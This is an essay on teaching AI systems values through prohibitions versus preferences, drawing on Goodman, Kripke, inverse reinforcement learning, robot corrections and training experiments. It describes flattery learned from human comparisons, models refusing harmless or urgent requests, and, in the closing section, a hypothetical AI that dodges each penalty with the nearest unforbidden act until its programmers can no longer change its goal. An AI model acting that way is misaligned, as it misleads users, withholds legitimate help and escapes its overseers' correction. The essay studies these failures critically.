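Even choices between gambles don't show which options are acceptable. Adding 2 to every score turns (2, 1, −1) into (4, 3, 1). The new scores lead to the same choices but make the cake's score positive. The guest needs the labels to know that the cake is forbidden and the choices to know what the fruit is worth. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that when two kinds of data each contain information the other lacks, combining them narrows the possibilities more than either does alone.

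Under all these scores, a forbidden act is just an act with a low score. Even if the cake scored −1,000, a guest who follows the scores should accept a one-in-a-million chance of taking it to have fruit instead of rice. The housemates might agree, or they might think that guests shouldn't risk taking other people's food at all. The guest can't learn which view they hold from the label "forbidden".

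### Rules that agree on every example so far

With labels of both kinds, Gold's learner can always succeed eventually, because every case turns up with its label at some point. But the guest often has to decide about a new food before anybody has labelled it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how little a finite set of examples settles about such cases. He called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same observations therefore support both the prediction that an emerald first examined after that date will be green and the prediction that it will be blue.

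Everything the guest hears in the kitchen in January fits the rule "don't take what someone is counting on". It also fits the rule "don't take what someone is counting on until the end of January, and after that take only what someone is counting on". Another hundred examples in January, positive or negative, would support both rules equally.

The guest can't dismiss the second rule as needlessly complicated, because which rule is simpler depends on the language used to state it. Goodman pointed out that someone who grew up with "grue" and a matching word, "bleen", would have to mention the date to explain what we mean by "green". The guest can't refuse to consider rules that mention dates either, since the housemates' rule about the birthday cake really did change on the day of the party.

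Goodman's solution was to trust the terms that people have long used to make successful predictions. W. V. Quine argued in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that people are born with a sense of which things are similar, and that natural selection has favoured a sense that works. This is persuasive for colours and berries, but it is less clear that evolution has equipped every learner to see a birthday cake, two eggs and a pot of yoghurt as the same kind of thing. Machines also have no evolutionary history to give them such a sense.

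Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a further doubt, about the teacher. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Their past sums fit both ordinary addition and "quaddition", which gives the same answers for numbers below 57 and the answer 5 for everything else. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that this person meant addition all along. Similarly, Ana may never have considered whether Ben can be counting on eggs he has forgotten buying. When the guest asks and she says "no, have them", it is hard to say whether she is reporting what she always meant or deciding it now. Hart's example of the toy car in the park raises the same question about laws.

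One answer is that Ana meant whatever she was disposed to say if asked. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so their dispositions alone can't distinguish someone who adds badly from someone who follows a different rule well. He reads Wittgenstein as answering that we say a person means addition when their answers agree with the community's often enough. If that is right, a guest from a similar home can learn quickly because they tend to continue from the examples as the housemates would. A learner with different tendencies could agree with the housemates about every past case and disagree about the next one.

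### Inferring what people want from what they do

A version of this problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. One of these gives everything a score of zero, so nothing a person does could be a mistake. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible, but presented this as a heuristic.

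Some of the ambiguity is harmless. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an expert's behaviour can't show whether their rewards include a bonus that depends only on the situation they are in. For example, the rewards could include 3 extra points for opening the fridge and 3 fewer for closing it. Anyone who leaves the fridge as they found it gets the same total as they would without the change (ignoring any discount for later rewards), so the change doesn't affect what they should do.

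Other ambiguities matter as soon as circumstances change. Suppose a learner works out that taking one of the sealed boxes is worth 0.5 to Ana on average. She might score fruit at 2 and cake at −1, or fruit at −1 and cake at 2. In another kitchen, where nine boxes in ten contain cake, a box would be worth −0.7 on the first set of scores and 1.7 on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if the score can depend on how an act turns out, many kinds of data leave the learned reward function essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that, for one standard model of behaviour, watching the same person in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity.

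These results assume that the learner knows how people turn their wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which covers everything that leads from wants to actions, including biases and mistakes. If Ana leaves Ben's eggs alone every morning, at least three descriptions fit:

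- She wants to leave the eggs for Ben, and she does what she wants.
- She wants to take the eggs, but she always does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing in particular, and leaving the eggs is just what she does.

All three predict the same behaviour in every kitchen, so further observation can't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Changing "does what she wants" to "does the opposite" and reversing the wants adds very little to a description. An account that only records what Ana does can be simpler than a realistic one, which has to include her actual wants, her forgetfulness and her bad habits. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, as Goodman had argued about "grue", and that their argument holds only for languages that are in some sense reasonable.

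They conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they go wrong, which observation alone can't supply. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. The conclusion also applies to teaching, because Ana's saying "Not the eggs" is itself behavior that the guest has to interpret. The guest can infer that she wants the eggs left alone only by assuming that she objects to things she doesn't want.

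*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody will realistically eliminate such ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose that a learner should keep all the reward functions that fit the feedback and choose the act whose worst-case loss is smallest. Suppose the guest with the train to catch knows only that the scores are either (2, 1, −1) or (5, 1, −1). Compared with the best choice, taking the rice would lose 1 point if the second set is right, and taking a box would lose half a point if the first set is right. A guest using this method to choose between the two would take the box.

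So a method designed to guard against the worst case can recommend risking the cake, because it measures loss only in points. Lazzati and Metelli's framework can also restrict the learner to plans that keep some unwanted effect below a limit. That could rule out the box, but someone has to tell the learner which effects count and where the limit is.

### Corrections as comparisons

A correction offers an alternative that may be far from ideal. A housemate who says "have the rice instead" may have suggested the rice only because they noticed it first. Roboticists increasingly treat corrections as comparisons between two actions rather than as demonstrations of the best one.

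This line of work goes back to Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*. Their example is a robot that carries a coffee mug too high above a table, so that a person pushes its arm down. Most earlier robots would treat the push as a disturbance and return to their original path once the person let go. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot works out what path the person probably had in mind, by bending the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push. It then changes the weights in its reward function:

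*θ*_new = *θ*_old + *α*(*Φ*_corrected − *Φ*_planned)

Here *θ* is a list of weights, one for each feature that might matter. *Φ* adds up each feature along a path, and *α* sets the speed of learning. If the total height is 10 for the planned path and 7 for the corrected path, and *α* is 0.1, the weight on height falls by 0.3. The robot will then prefer lower paths for the rest of the task.

In a user study, people corrected a robot arm that was tilting a cup, moving too high above a table or passing over a laptop. They spent less time and effort on corrections in all three tasks when the robot learned from them. The researchers chose the desired behaviour and showed it to the participants, so the study tests whether people can convey a given objective, not whether the robot can discover the participants' own objectives. In an example from a follow-up, *Physical Interaction as Communication*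 (2021), the robot learned to avoid a laptop after four corrections. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that a robot should interpret successive corrections in relation to each other.

The timing of an objection can also be informative. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm as it moved objects. They treated each corrected path as better than what the robot had been about to do, but not necessarily as the path the person most wanted. They also tried assuming that the person had judged the robot's behaviour to be getting steadily worse until they intervened. Comparisons with the corrected path were especially useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while the behaviour before the intervention was better for predicting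 when the person would intervene. Combining the two approaches worked well for both purposes, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the learned scores to control a robot.

A housemate may watch the guest take out a pan and find the oil without objecting, then say "not those" when the guest reaches for the eggs. The guest can infer that the pan and the oil were probably fine.

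But a correction often changes several things at once, like the negative examples that differed from an arch in too many ways. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that when a person pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table's edge, takes a longer path and changes its posture. They propose letting the person move the laptop instead and leave the robot's path unchanged. Only the laptop's position then changes, so the edit resembles one of Winston's near misses.

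They tested this on a simulated table where a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. None of their models learned from corrections to the robot's path that the laptop was the reason for them. One model came close to the right answer when it learned from examples in which the laptop's position changed instead. The researchers made all these examples themselves, so it is unclear whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

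Another of their tests shows that a correction can't teach a robot to use a property it has no information about. The robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. An older method, which had no information about whether the cup was open, learned the same thing for open and closed cups. Some models could distinguish the two because the researchers had already included "open" among the properties available to them.

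### Why the learner and teacher need shared concepts

In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) argue that a learner can't infer what people value without knowing which concepts those people use. In their example, Alice prefers a family bakery to a fast food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

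The researchers built simple mazes with the same structure and compared two computer models. One assumed that the walker understood the whole maze, while the other allowed for the possibility that the walker didn't know about the shortcuts. In one case, the walker didn't know about the shortcuts and preferred a goal that could sometimes be reached only by taking one. The first model confidently inferred the wrong preference, and the second inferred the right one. Of 100 people who watched the same walks, 70% gave the right answer in this case, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier cases. The researchers also asked them whether the walker had understood the shortcuts, which may have prompted some of them to think about it.

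The study shows that a learner can go wrong by assuming that the other person sees the situation as the learner does. The guest might make the same mistake about a housemate who leaves the rice alone. The housemate may dislike rice, or she may think it belongs to someone else.

A learner also picks up people's values faster if it shares their sense of similarity. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) asked people to rate 50 briefly described acts, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office", for how moral each was and how similar they were to each other. They then trained simple programs to choose the more moral acts. Each program took its measure of similarity from one of a range of language models and learned from scores for 25 of the acts.

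Programs whose similarity judgements were closer to people's chose fewer immoral acts while learning. They also did better with the other 25 acts, which were new to them. The pattern held for most of ten values, including honesty and fairness, though not clearly for judgements of how difficult an act was. Human-like similarity judgements were not the most useful kind when the task was to prefer acts with longer descriptions, which has nothing to do with values.

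Language models differ in many ways, so this comparison alone wouldn't show that similarity was responsible. But Wynn and colleagues also ran simulations in which they scrambled a program's measure of similarity, and its performance fell as they scrambled more of it. Beyond a certain point, the program generalised so badly that it did worse than one that ignored similarity and learned about each act separately.

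These results offer a practical answer to Goodman for familiar kinds of act. A learner that judges similarity as people do will rarely consider a rule like the one about the end of January. But the 50 acts were all easy to imagine doing, and the raters were English speakers in the United States.

### The burrito

A comment on the web post *Communicating concepts in value learning* describes a case in which familiar similarities would not be enough. Suppose we want an AI with superhuman engineering ability to make a burrito. We show it millions of acceptable burritos, along with millions of unacceptable ones and other objects, all correctly labelled. We then ask it to build something more like the positive examples than the negative ones.

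The AI might build a burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot inside. None of the examples contains such a robot, and the burrito matches the good ones in every other respect, so it is closer to them than to the bad ones. The same is true of a burrito containing a poison that has never existed before. The examples include only things that people or nature have been able to make, while the AI can choose from a much larger set.

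"Similar to the good burritos" is a simple rule, unlike "grue", and it would work well for an ordinary cook, because nearly everything a cook could make that looks and tastes like a burrito is safe to eat. The rule becomes dangerous when a designer can search far beyond the examples, particularly if the designer also has another goal, such as a longer shelf life. Another million burritos from ordinary kitchens would not remove this danger. Labelling the robot as unacceptable would rule out that burrito but not the poisoned one.

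Someone replying in the same discussion suggests that the AI might learn better features for judging similarity by building a general model of the world. They doubt that even a superintelligence would learn to detect what is safe for humans from a million detailed scans of burritos, and would trust it more if it had also seen people eat burritos and what happened afterwards. An AI that knew that people eat burritos and want to stay healthy could reject the robot and the poison without having seen either. Similarly, a guest who knows why Ana wants the yoghurt can see that replacing it with an identical empty pot would not help her.

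## The argument that prohibitions are enough

Cheng argues that teaching values only by saying what is wrong is the better method for much of what matters in AI safety. This may look unpromising if even a complete list of right and wrong acts leaves so much out. His argument starts from two questions that a company could ask people who judge a language model's answers.

The first is "Which answer is better?" This depends on who is asking and what they already know. The right amount of detail varies with the reader's expertise, which also affects what counts as helpful or concise, so Cheng thinks no finite set of comparisons could capture what people want. The second question, "What is wrong with this answer?", has simpler replies. Perhaps the answer contradicts itself, or includes instructions for writing malware. Cheng's argument about such replies has four premises:

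1. Prohibitions are discrete and finite. An answer either contains a made-up citation or it doesn't, and someone could in principle write out the whole list of errors.
2. They hold across contexts. A false statement doesn't become true when a different person asks.
3. Each one only shrinks the space of allowed behaviour. A new prohibition never makes a forbidden answer acceptable again, whereas a new preference can conflict with an old one.
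4. After enough prohibitions, whatever remains is roughly acceptable, even if the model never learns which answer is best.

Cheng draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that one counterexample refutes a general claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. He also draws on the writer Nassim Taleb, whose principle of *via negativa* says that under great uncertainty it is safer to remove what is harmful than to add what seems good. Taleb gives the example of chess grandmasters, who usually win by not losing.

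The argument fits much of ordinary experience. Housemates who could never agree on the best dinner can still agree that nobody should eat the birthday cake before the party. Criminal law also consists largely of prohibitions, and people are free to choose among the actions it doesn't prohibit.

Cheng would still use preferences to teach helpfulness, creativity and tone. His claim is that prohibitions should teach safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

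### How long the list is

Cheng's contrast between prohibitions and preferences comes partly from counting prohibitions as general rules and preferences as individual cases. If each prohibition ruled out one particular answer, the list would never end, because there are infinitely many false statements like "Paris is the capital of Germany". A list of general prohibitions, such as "say nothing false", can be short, but so can a list of positive rules, such as "tell the truth and answer the question".

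He could reply that people apply negative rules more reliably. A reader can check whether a citation exists without knowing how to write a good essay. Someone asked to choose between two bad answers has to prefer one, but could reject both if asked what was wrong with them. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) found signs of this problem in a widely used collection of comparisons. The answers people preferred were only slightly less harmful than the ones they rejected, and a worrying number were toxic. A model trained to imitate the preferred answers would learn some of that toxicity.

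This reply is persuasive, but it supports a weaker premise, that people may recognise many errors more reliably than they recognise good answers, whether or not the errors form a finite list.

### The same act in different contexts

"Do not reveal private data" is one of Cheng's examples. A doctor should tell a patient her blood test result but should not tell the patient's employer, so the rule forbids a disclosure in one conversation that is required in the other. Instructions for throwing a punch might likewise be fine in a self-defence class but wrong in a message to someone planning an attack.

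Adding the missing condition gives a rule that holds everywhere, such as "do not reveal private data to anyone who isn't entitled to it". But the model then has to work out who is entitled to what, which depends on who is asking and why. According to Cheng, these same features make preferences impossible to specify.

Alternatively, one could keep the blunt rule and accept that it will sometimes forbid the right thing. This seems sensible for a small number of severe dangers. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, so a rule against explaining it does little harm. A blunt rule against sharing private data would do a lot of harm, because people ask about their own medical results and bank accounts every day.

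### What remains after many prohibitions

The third premise is true by definition as long as nobody withdraws or limits a prohibition. In practice people do, as the housemates did when they offered the guest cake after the party. They may also have to withdraw or limit one when two prohibitions conflict.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of such a conflict, although it presents it for another purpose. A language model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its own answer to a question about stealing, following a randomly chosen instruction each time. The third criticism was that the answer should have mentioned that theft is illegal, so the model added this. The fourth was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, so the model removed it. If both criticisms were permanent prohibitions, no answer about stealing could satisfy them.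 Someone would have to limit one of them, perhaps to conversations with children, and some forbidden answers would become acceptable again.

Even when prohibitions never conflict, ruling out more bad answers does not guarantee that most of the remaining answers are good. Suppose a model gives good answers 60% of the time, bad answers that a rule forbids 30% of the time, and bad answers that no rule mentions 10% of the time. If the model stops giving the forbidden answers and the others keep their relative frequencies, 60 out of every 70 answers will be good, or about 86%. Suppose a second model gives good answers 2% of the time, forbidden answers 90% of the time, and bad answers that no rule mentions 8% of the time. Prohibitions remove far more of this model's answers, but only 20% of the remaining ones are good.

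Cheng replies that language models resemble the first case. Once prohibitions have narrowed the space enough, he says, a model's competence from pretraining will produce acceptable answers within it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, mostly written by people and full of examples of people explaining things, keeping promises and apologising. The fourth premise is therefore most plausible for a learner that has already seen many positive examples. Criminal law similarly relies on adults already knowing how to hold a job and be a decent neighbour.

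A model can also obey any list of forbidden acts by doing nothing. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless. A rule like "do not refuse a harmless request" would forbid this, but it is a demand for help phrased as a prohibition, and it doesn't show the model what good help looks like.

Cheng can answer that his division of labour already deals with this, because the model would learn to be helpful from preferences, and prohibitions would keep it safe. But helpfulness and safety are hard to separate when silence does harm. If someone writes that a child has just swallowed bleach, a model that declines to answer is neither helpful nor safe. The division works better when declining does little harm. In those cases prohibitions can be enough for acceptable conduct, as the example of the guest who ends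 up eating only rice shows.

### What Popper's asymmetry supports

Popper's asymmetry is between refuting a general claim and proving one, so it does not favour a "no" over a "yes". "Not the yoghurt" refutes the claim that everything in the kitchen is allowed, and "do have some jam" refutes the claim that everything sweet is forbidden just as decisively.

Prohibitions that guide future conduct are general claims drawn from instances. Suppose a guest hears "not the yoghurt", "not the cake" and "not the eggs", and concludes that nobody may take food that someone is counting on. The guest has generalised from three cases, and by Popper's reasoning, no number of further prohibitions would prove the rule. A guest who remembered only the three prohibitions would avoid generalising, but would have no guidance about anything else in the fridge.

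Cheng could give a better reply. "This answer is acceptable" can be a general claim that the answer has no serious fault of any kind. One serious fault refutes that claim, but establishing it requires checking for every possible one. A judge can therefore be sure of a "no" sooner than of a "yes". This asymmetry helps explain why people might label errors more reliably than good answers.

But the same asymmetry makes a "yes" more informative to the learner. Suppose an acceptable answer has to meet ten requirements. A "yes" means the model's answer met all ten, while a bare "no" means only that it failed at least one, which leaves 1,023 possible combinations of failures. Cheng's proposal reduces this difficulty by asking people to name the fault. Even then, the model learns about one requirement and may get no information about the other nine.

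Taleb's principle is a good guide when a tolerable default already exists. A guest who isn't sure whether leftover mushrooms are safe can eat something else. But a chess player has to move, and avoiding blunders requires knowing which positions are worth having. For a language model, the default is again what it learned in pretraining.

### Flattery

Cheng uses the contrast between preferences and prohibitions to explain why chatbots flatter people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people choose between pairs of answers. A company trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Each comparison reduces everything the person cares about to a single choice. Cheng thinks much of the detail disappears but one simple pattern survives, which is that people tend to like answers that agree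 with them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that all five AI assistants they tested consistently flattered users. In existing data, answers that matched a user's views were more likely to be preferred in comparisons, and people sometimes preferred convincing flattery to a correct answer. Cheng takes the mechanism from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). If a model's agreeable answers already score higher on average than its others, training towards higher scores will make it agree more often. Even a small difference is enough, because training can push in the same direction many times.

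Newer evidence counts against Cheng's strong claim that the problem lies in the structure of comparisons and that no amount of preference data could remove it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far answers in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. In one collection, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did 35.5% of the time and less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Ties were the most common result in all three.

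People's preference for agreement was often clearest when the user was right, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't flattery. When users made mistaken moral claims, the results varied between datasets. The gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, so people there slightly preferred answers that agreed less. Comparisons therefore don't have to reward flattery, and whether they do seems to depend on who makes them and what the organisers ask for.

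Part of Cheng's explanation still holds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general. They also found a cause unrelated to comparisons. Across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven points, without further training.

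Prohibitions could carry the same bias, since a person who dislikes being contradicted may report the contradiction as an error. Cheng could answer that asking "what is wrong?" makes people name a fault that others can check. That should help when the dispute is about a fact, such as the capital of Germany, but less when someone wants to hear that they treated their sister fairly.

### Learning from wrong answers to maths problems

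Cheng's most striking evidence comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 7,500 maths problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a program marked every attempt right or wrong. One version of the training used only the wrong attempts and made them less likely. Another used only the right attempts and made them more likely. The researchers then tested the models on new problems:

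| Training | Right in a single attempt | Right at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Right attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Both (a standard method, PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |

Training on errors alone did better than training on correct attempts alone, and almost as well as training on both. It also preserved the variety of the model's answers, which is why the model could still solve so many problems when it had 256 attempts.

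To see how a model can improve without rewards for correct answers, suppose it is about to write a number. It gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" a probability of 0.4 and "banana" a probability of 0.01. It writes "6", which turns out to be wrong. Training lowers the score of "6" and raises the score of every other option *v* in proportion to

*π*ᵥ × *π*₆

where *π* is the probability the model gave each option. The push towards "7" is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the push towards "banana" is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so "7" gains 40 times as much. The wrong answer doesn't indicate that 7 is right. The model already considered 7 likely, and the training makes use of that.

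The first row of the table shows that before this training, the model could already solve nearly 97% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. Training on errors made it more consistent, and Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining existing knowledge. The method is like telling a guest who grew up in shared houses "not that one" and relying on them to choose something sensible instead.

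The training used only negative examples, but somebody had to supply the correct answers so that the program could mark the attempts. Maths problems come with such answers, unlike disputes about fairness. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the method would work for subjective tasks. They also report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of training steps on errors alone. A version that also trained on correct attempts, at a tenth of the weight, did not decline and matched the best single-attempt score in the table.

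Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tried the method on three models and got mixed results. A maths model from the same Qwen2.5 family improved when it learned from errors alone, but less than when it also learned from correct attempts. A model that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger one got worse when trained on only errors or only correct attempts. The third, a general-purpose model, made no steady progress from errors alone. It eventually produced garbled text because the training kept moving probability from likely words to irrelevant ones. When it learned only from correct attempts, it began to guess answers without working them out.

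These experiments also give Cheng some support. For the maths model, the best mixture gave errors twice the weight of correct attempts. The kind of error may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that language models learn much more from near misses than from randomly chosen wrong answers, as one would expect from Winston's arch program.

Cheng expects more capable models to have more negative knowledge and therefore to give shorter, denser answers. Tang and colleagues found that training on errors made answers longer, while training on correct attempts made them shorter. This is not what Cheng's prediction would suggest, but the models were writing out chains of reasoning, so the result may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

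### Learning from harmful answers

The experiment by Duan and colleagues is closer to value learning, because the task was to avoid harmful answers. They used about 14,000 prompts, each with an answer that people had labelled as harmful, and trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, to move away from those answers. As the better alternative, the training used 11 answers that the model itself generated for each prompt, with no human-labelled good answers. The model generated them while following various instructions, including moral ones.

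The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. A separate model scored the harmfulness of each version's answers, and GPT-4 judged how often they were better than the original model's, with ties not counted as wins.

| Version | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.36 | – |
| Full method | −4.27 | 61.82% |
| Without the model's own answers | −0.91 | 34.32% |
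| With its own answers, but without the instructions | 1.09 | 21.81% |
| Standard training on human-labelled pairs (DPO) | −1.02 | 32.43% |

The full method beat standard training on pairs by a wide margin, even though people had labelled only harmful answers for it. But the model also learned from its own answers, which it produced with instructions to guide it. When it learned from negative examples alone (third row), it became less harmful than the original but lost most of the benefit. When it produced its own answers without the instructions (fourth row), it hardly improved. Some of those answers were probably harmful, which would make them worse than no positive examples at all.

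So Cheng's description of the method as learning only from rejected answers is true of the human labels but not of the training. The model had already learned something about what a moral answer looks like, and the instructions prompted it to produce examples. The experiment is good evidence that people don't have to write or pick those examples themselves, but it doesn't show that learning is possible without any.

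Other results from the same paper bear on Cheng's argument. When the researchers kept the human-labelled harmful answers and used the standard method with the model's own answers as the good ones, the win rate rose from 32.43% to 52.40%. This suggests that the human-labelled good answers were the weak part of the data, although the second dataset was also about six times as large. In a test on another small model, adding higher-quality good answers barely changed the harmfulness score (from −15.13 to −15.35) but raised the helpfulness score from −2.16 to 0.78, as we would expect from Cheng's concession about helpfulness.

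### Forgetting facts

In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied how to make a model forget things it had learned, using facts that had nothing to do with values. They took a model trained on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors and tried to make it behave as if it had never read about some of them.

The obvious method is to reverse the usual training and make the unwanted answers less and less likely. This soon ruins the model, which starts to write gibberish, because the training keeps pushing at full strength after the model has forgotten the answer. Zhang and colleagues' method multiplies each push by

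*W* = 2*p*^*β* / (*p*^*β* + *p*₀^*β*)

where *p* is the current probability of the unwanted answer, *p*₀ is its probability before training, and *β* controls how quickly the pushing fades. At the start *p* equals *p*₀, so *W* is 1. If *β* is 1 and the answer has become a hundred times less likely, *W* falls to about 0.02 and the training nearly stops.

The method can work with negative examples only, and it is much more stable than the older one. But when the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, it forgot them properly and stayed useful only if it was also trained on material to remember. Up to a point, the added material also improved the forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it helped the model keep the general form of a good answer while losing the particular facts. Here, too, prohibitions worked better when the model was also trained on what to keep.

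### Weighing good examples against bad ones

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained models on unpaired answers, each labelled desirable or undesirable. The data came from general conversations with assistants, so the labels reflected a mix of values, usefulness and accuracy. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people feel losses more strongly than gains. Cheng infers that the method works because a rejection carries more information than an approval.

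In the result most favourable to him, the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers, and a 7-billion-parameter model still did better than one trained on complete pairs by the standard method. However, they multiplied the weight of each remaining desirable answer by 13.33, so the desirable answers together counted for a third more than the undesirable ones, although there were only a tenth as many.

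Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the total weight of desirable answers between one and one and a half times that of undesirable ones. They say this is because producing good answers matters more on most tests than avoiding bad ones, which is nearly the opposite of Cheng's reading. In one experiment, halving the weight of the desirable answers cut the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, while doubling it cut the score only to 45.3. They suggest that undesirable answers may deserve more weight in tasks such as preventing toxic language. That would support Cheng on safety, but they offer it only as a possibility.

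### Whether Anthropic's constitution was mainly negative

Cheng presents Constitutional AI, the method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, as a working model of his proposal. He describes its "constitution", a set of written principles, as primarily a list of things the model should not do. That description fits only one of the document's two sets of 16 principles.

The model used the first set of principles to criticize and rewrite its answers. Fifteen of the sixteen are instructions to find and remove a fault, such as racism, sexism or encouragement of crime. The other is to check whether the answer is what a sensitive friend or therapist might say. Although this set is mainly negative, Bai and colleagues trained the model to produce the rewritten answers, so each criticism ended in a positive example, like a housemate's "not the eggs, have the rice".

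The second set guided a model that chose between two answers. Under only four of its 16 principles did the model just have to pick the less harmful answer. The other 12 name at least one quality the answer should have, such as being wise, polite, honest or thoughtful. All 16 are questions about which answer is better by some standard, and Cheng objects mainly to questions of that form. Training then used the resulting 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

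Bai and colleagues made a model less harmful without any human labels for harm, and crowdworkers preferred it to models trained with such labels. But the method used criticisms, rewritten answers, comparisons and descriptions of good character, so prohibitions alone can't explain its success. One of its principles is to choose the answer that sounds most like a wise and peaceful person, such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. A model can follow this principle only if it has already learned from pretraining how such people spoke.

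## What AI systems learn when unwanted behaviour is penalised

Cheng expects that after enough prohibitions, the remaining acts will be roughly acceptable. Whether the learner then behaves acceptably depends on how it chooses among them. Suppose a guest could do 1,000 things in a house, 100 of them are unacceptable, and the housemates have forbidden 99 of those. A guest who picks at random from the other 901 has about a 0.1% chance of picking the last unacceptable one, but a guest who always does what they would enjoy most may pick it every time.

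Developers train AI systems to succeed at tasks, so these systems resemble the second guest more than the first. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The model could easily find a high-scoring approach that nobody has forbidden, whether or not anyone would approve of it.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an agent that considers some act the best way to reach its goal. Its designers dislike the act and penalise it. The agent still has the same goal, so it is likely to choose a very similar act that the penalty doesn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave this problem its name.

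Suppose a guest cares only about enjoying the food, and each prohibition takes 100 points off whatever it covers:

| Food | Enjoyment | After "don't eat the birthday cake" | After "or pick bits off it" | After "or eat the other party food" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of birthday cake | 10 | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| Icing scraped off the cake | 9 | 9 | −91 | −91 |
| Trifle for the party | 8 | 8 | 8 | −92 |
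| Bread and jam | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ben's two eggs | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **The guest takes** | cake | icing | trifle | bread and jam |

After three prohibitions the guest behaves well without having learned the housemates' value, though the housemates might think they have taught it. The guest leaves Ben's eggs alone only because bread and jam is nicer, and will take the eggs when the bread runs out. If Ana brings home chocolates for her mother, worth 9 to the guest, the guest will take those first.

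The earlier guest was trying to work out what the housemates wanted and used each "no" as evidence, whereas this guest treats a "no" only as a penalty. The housemates need one prohibition for every unacceptable food that the guest prefers to the best acceptable one, and another whenever someone buys a new food of this kind. They could need fewer prohibitions by offering something better. If they baked the guest a pudding worth 9.5, they would only have to forbid the cake, but the guest would still have learned nothing about what they want.

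Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty of 100 points for that, so it turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a drug that isn't on their list. After further penalties, it considers building a machine to administer heroin, paying people to do so, and advertising heroin. Eventually it goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. Later it discovers that it could alter people's brains so that they produce their own opiates, and by then the programmers can no longer change its goal.

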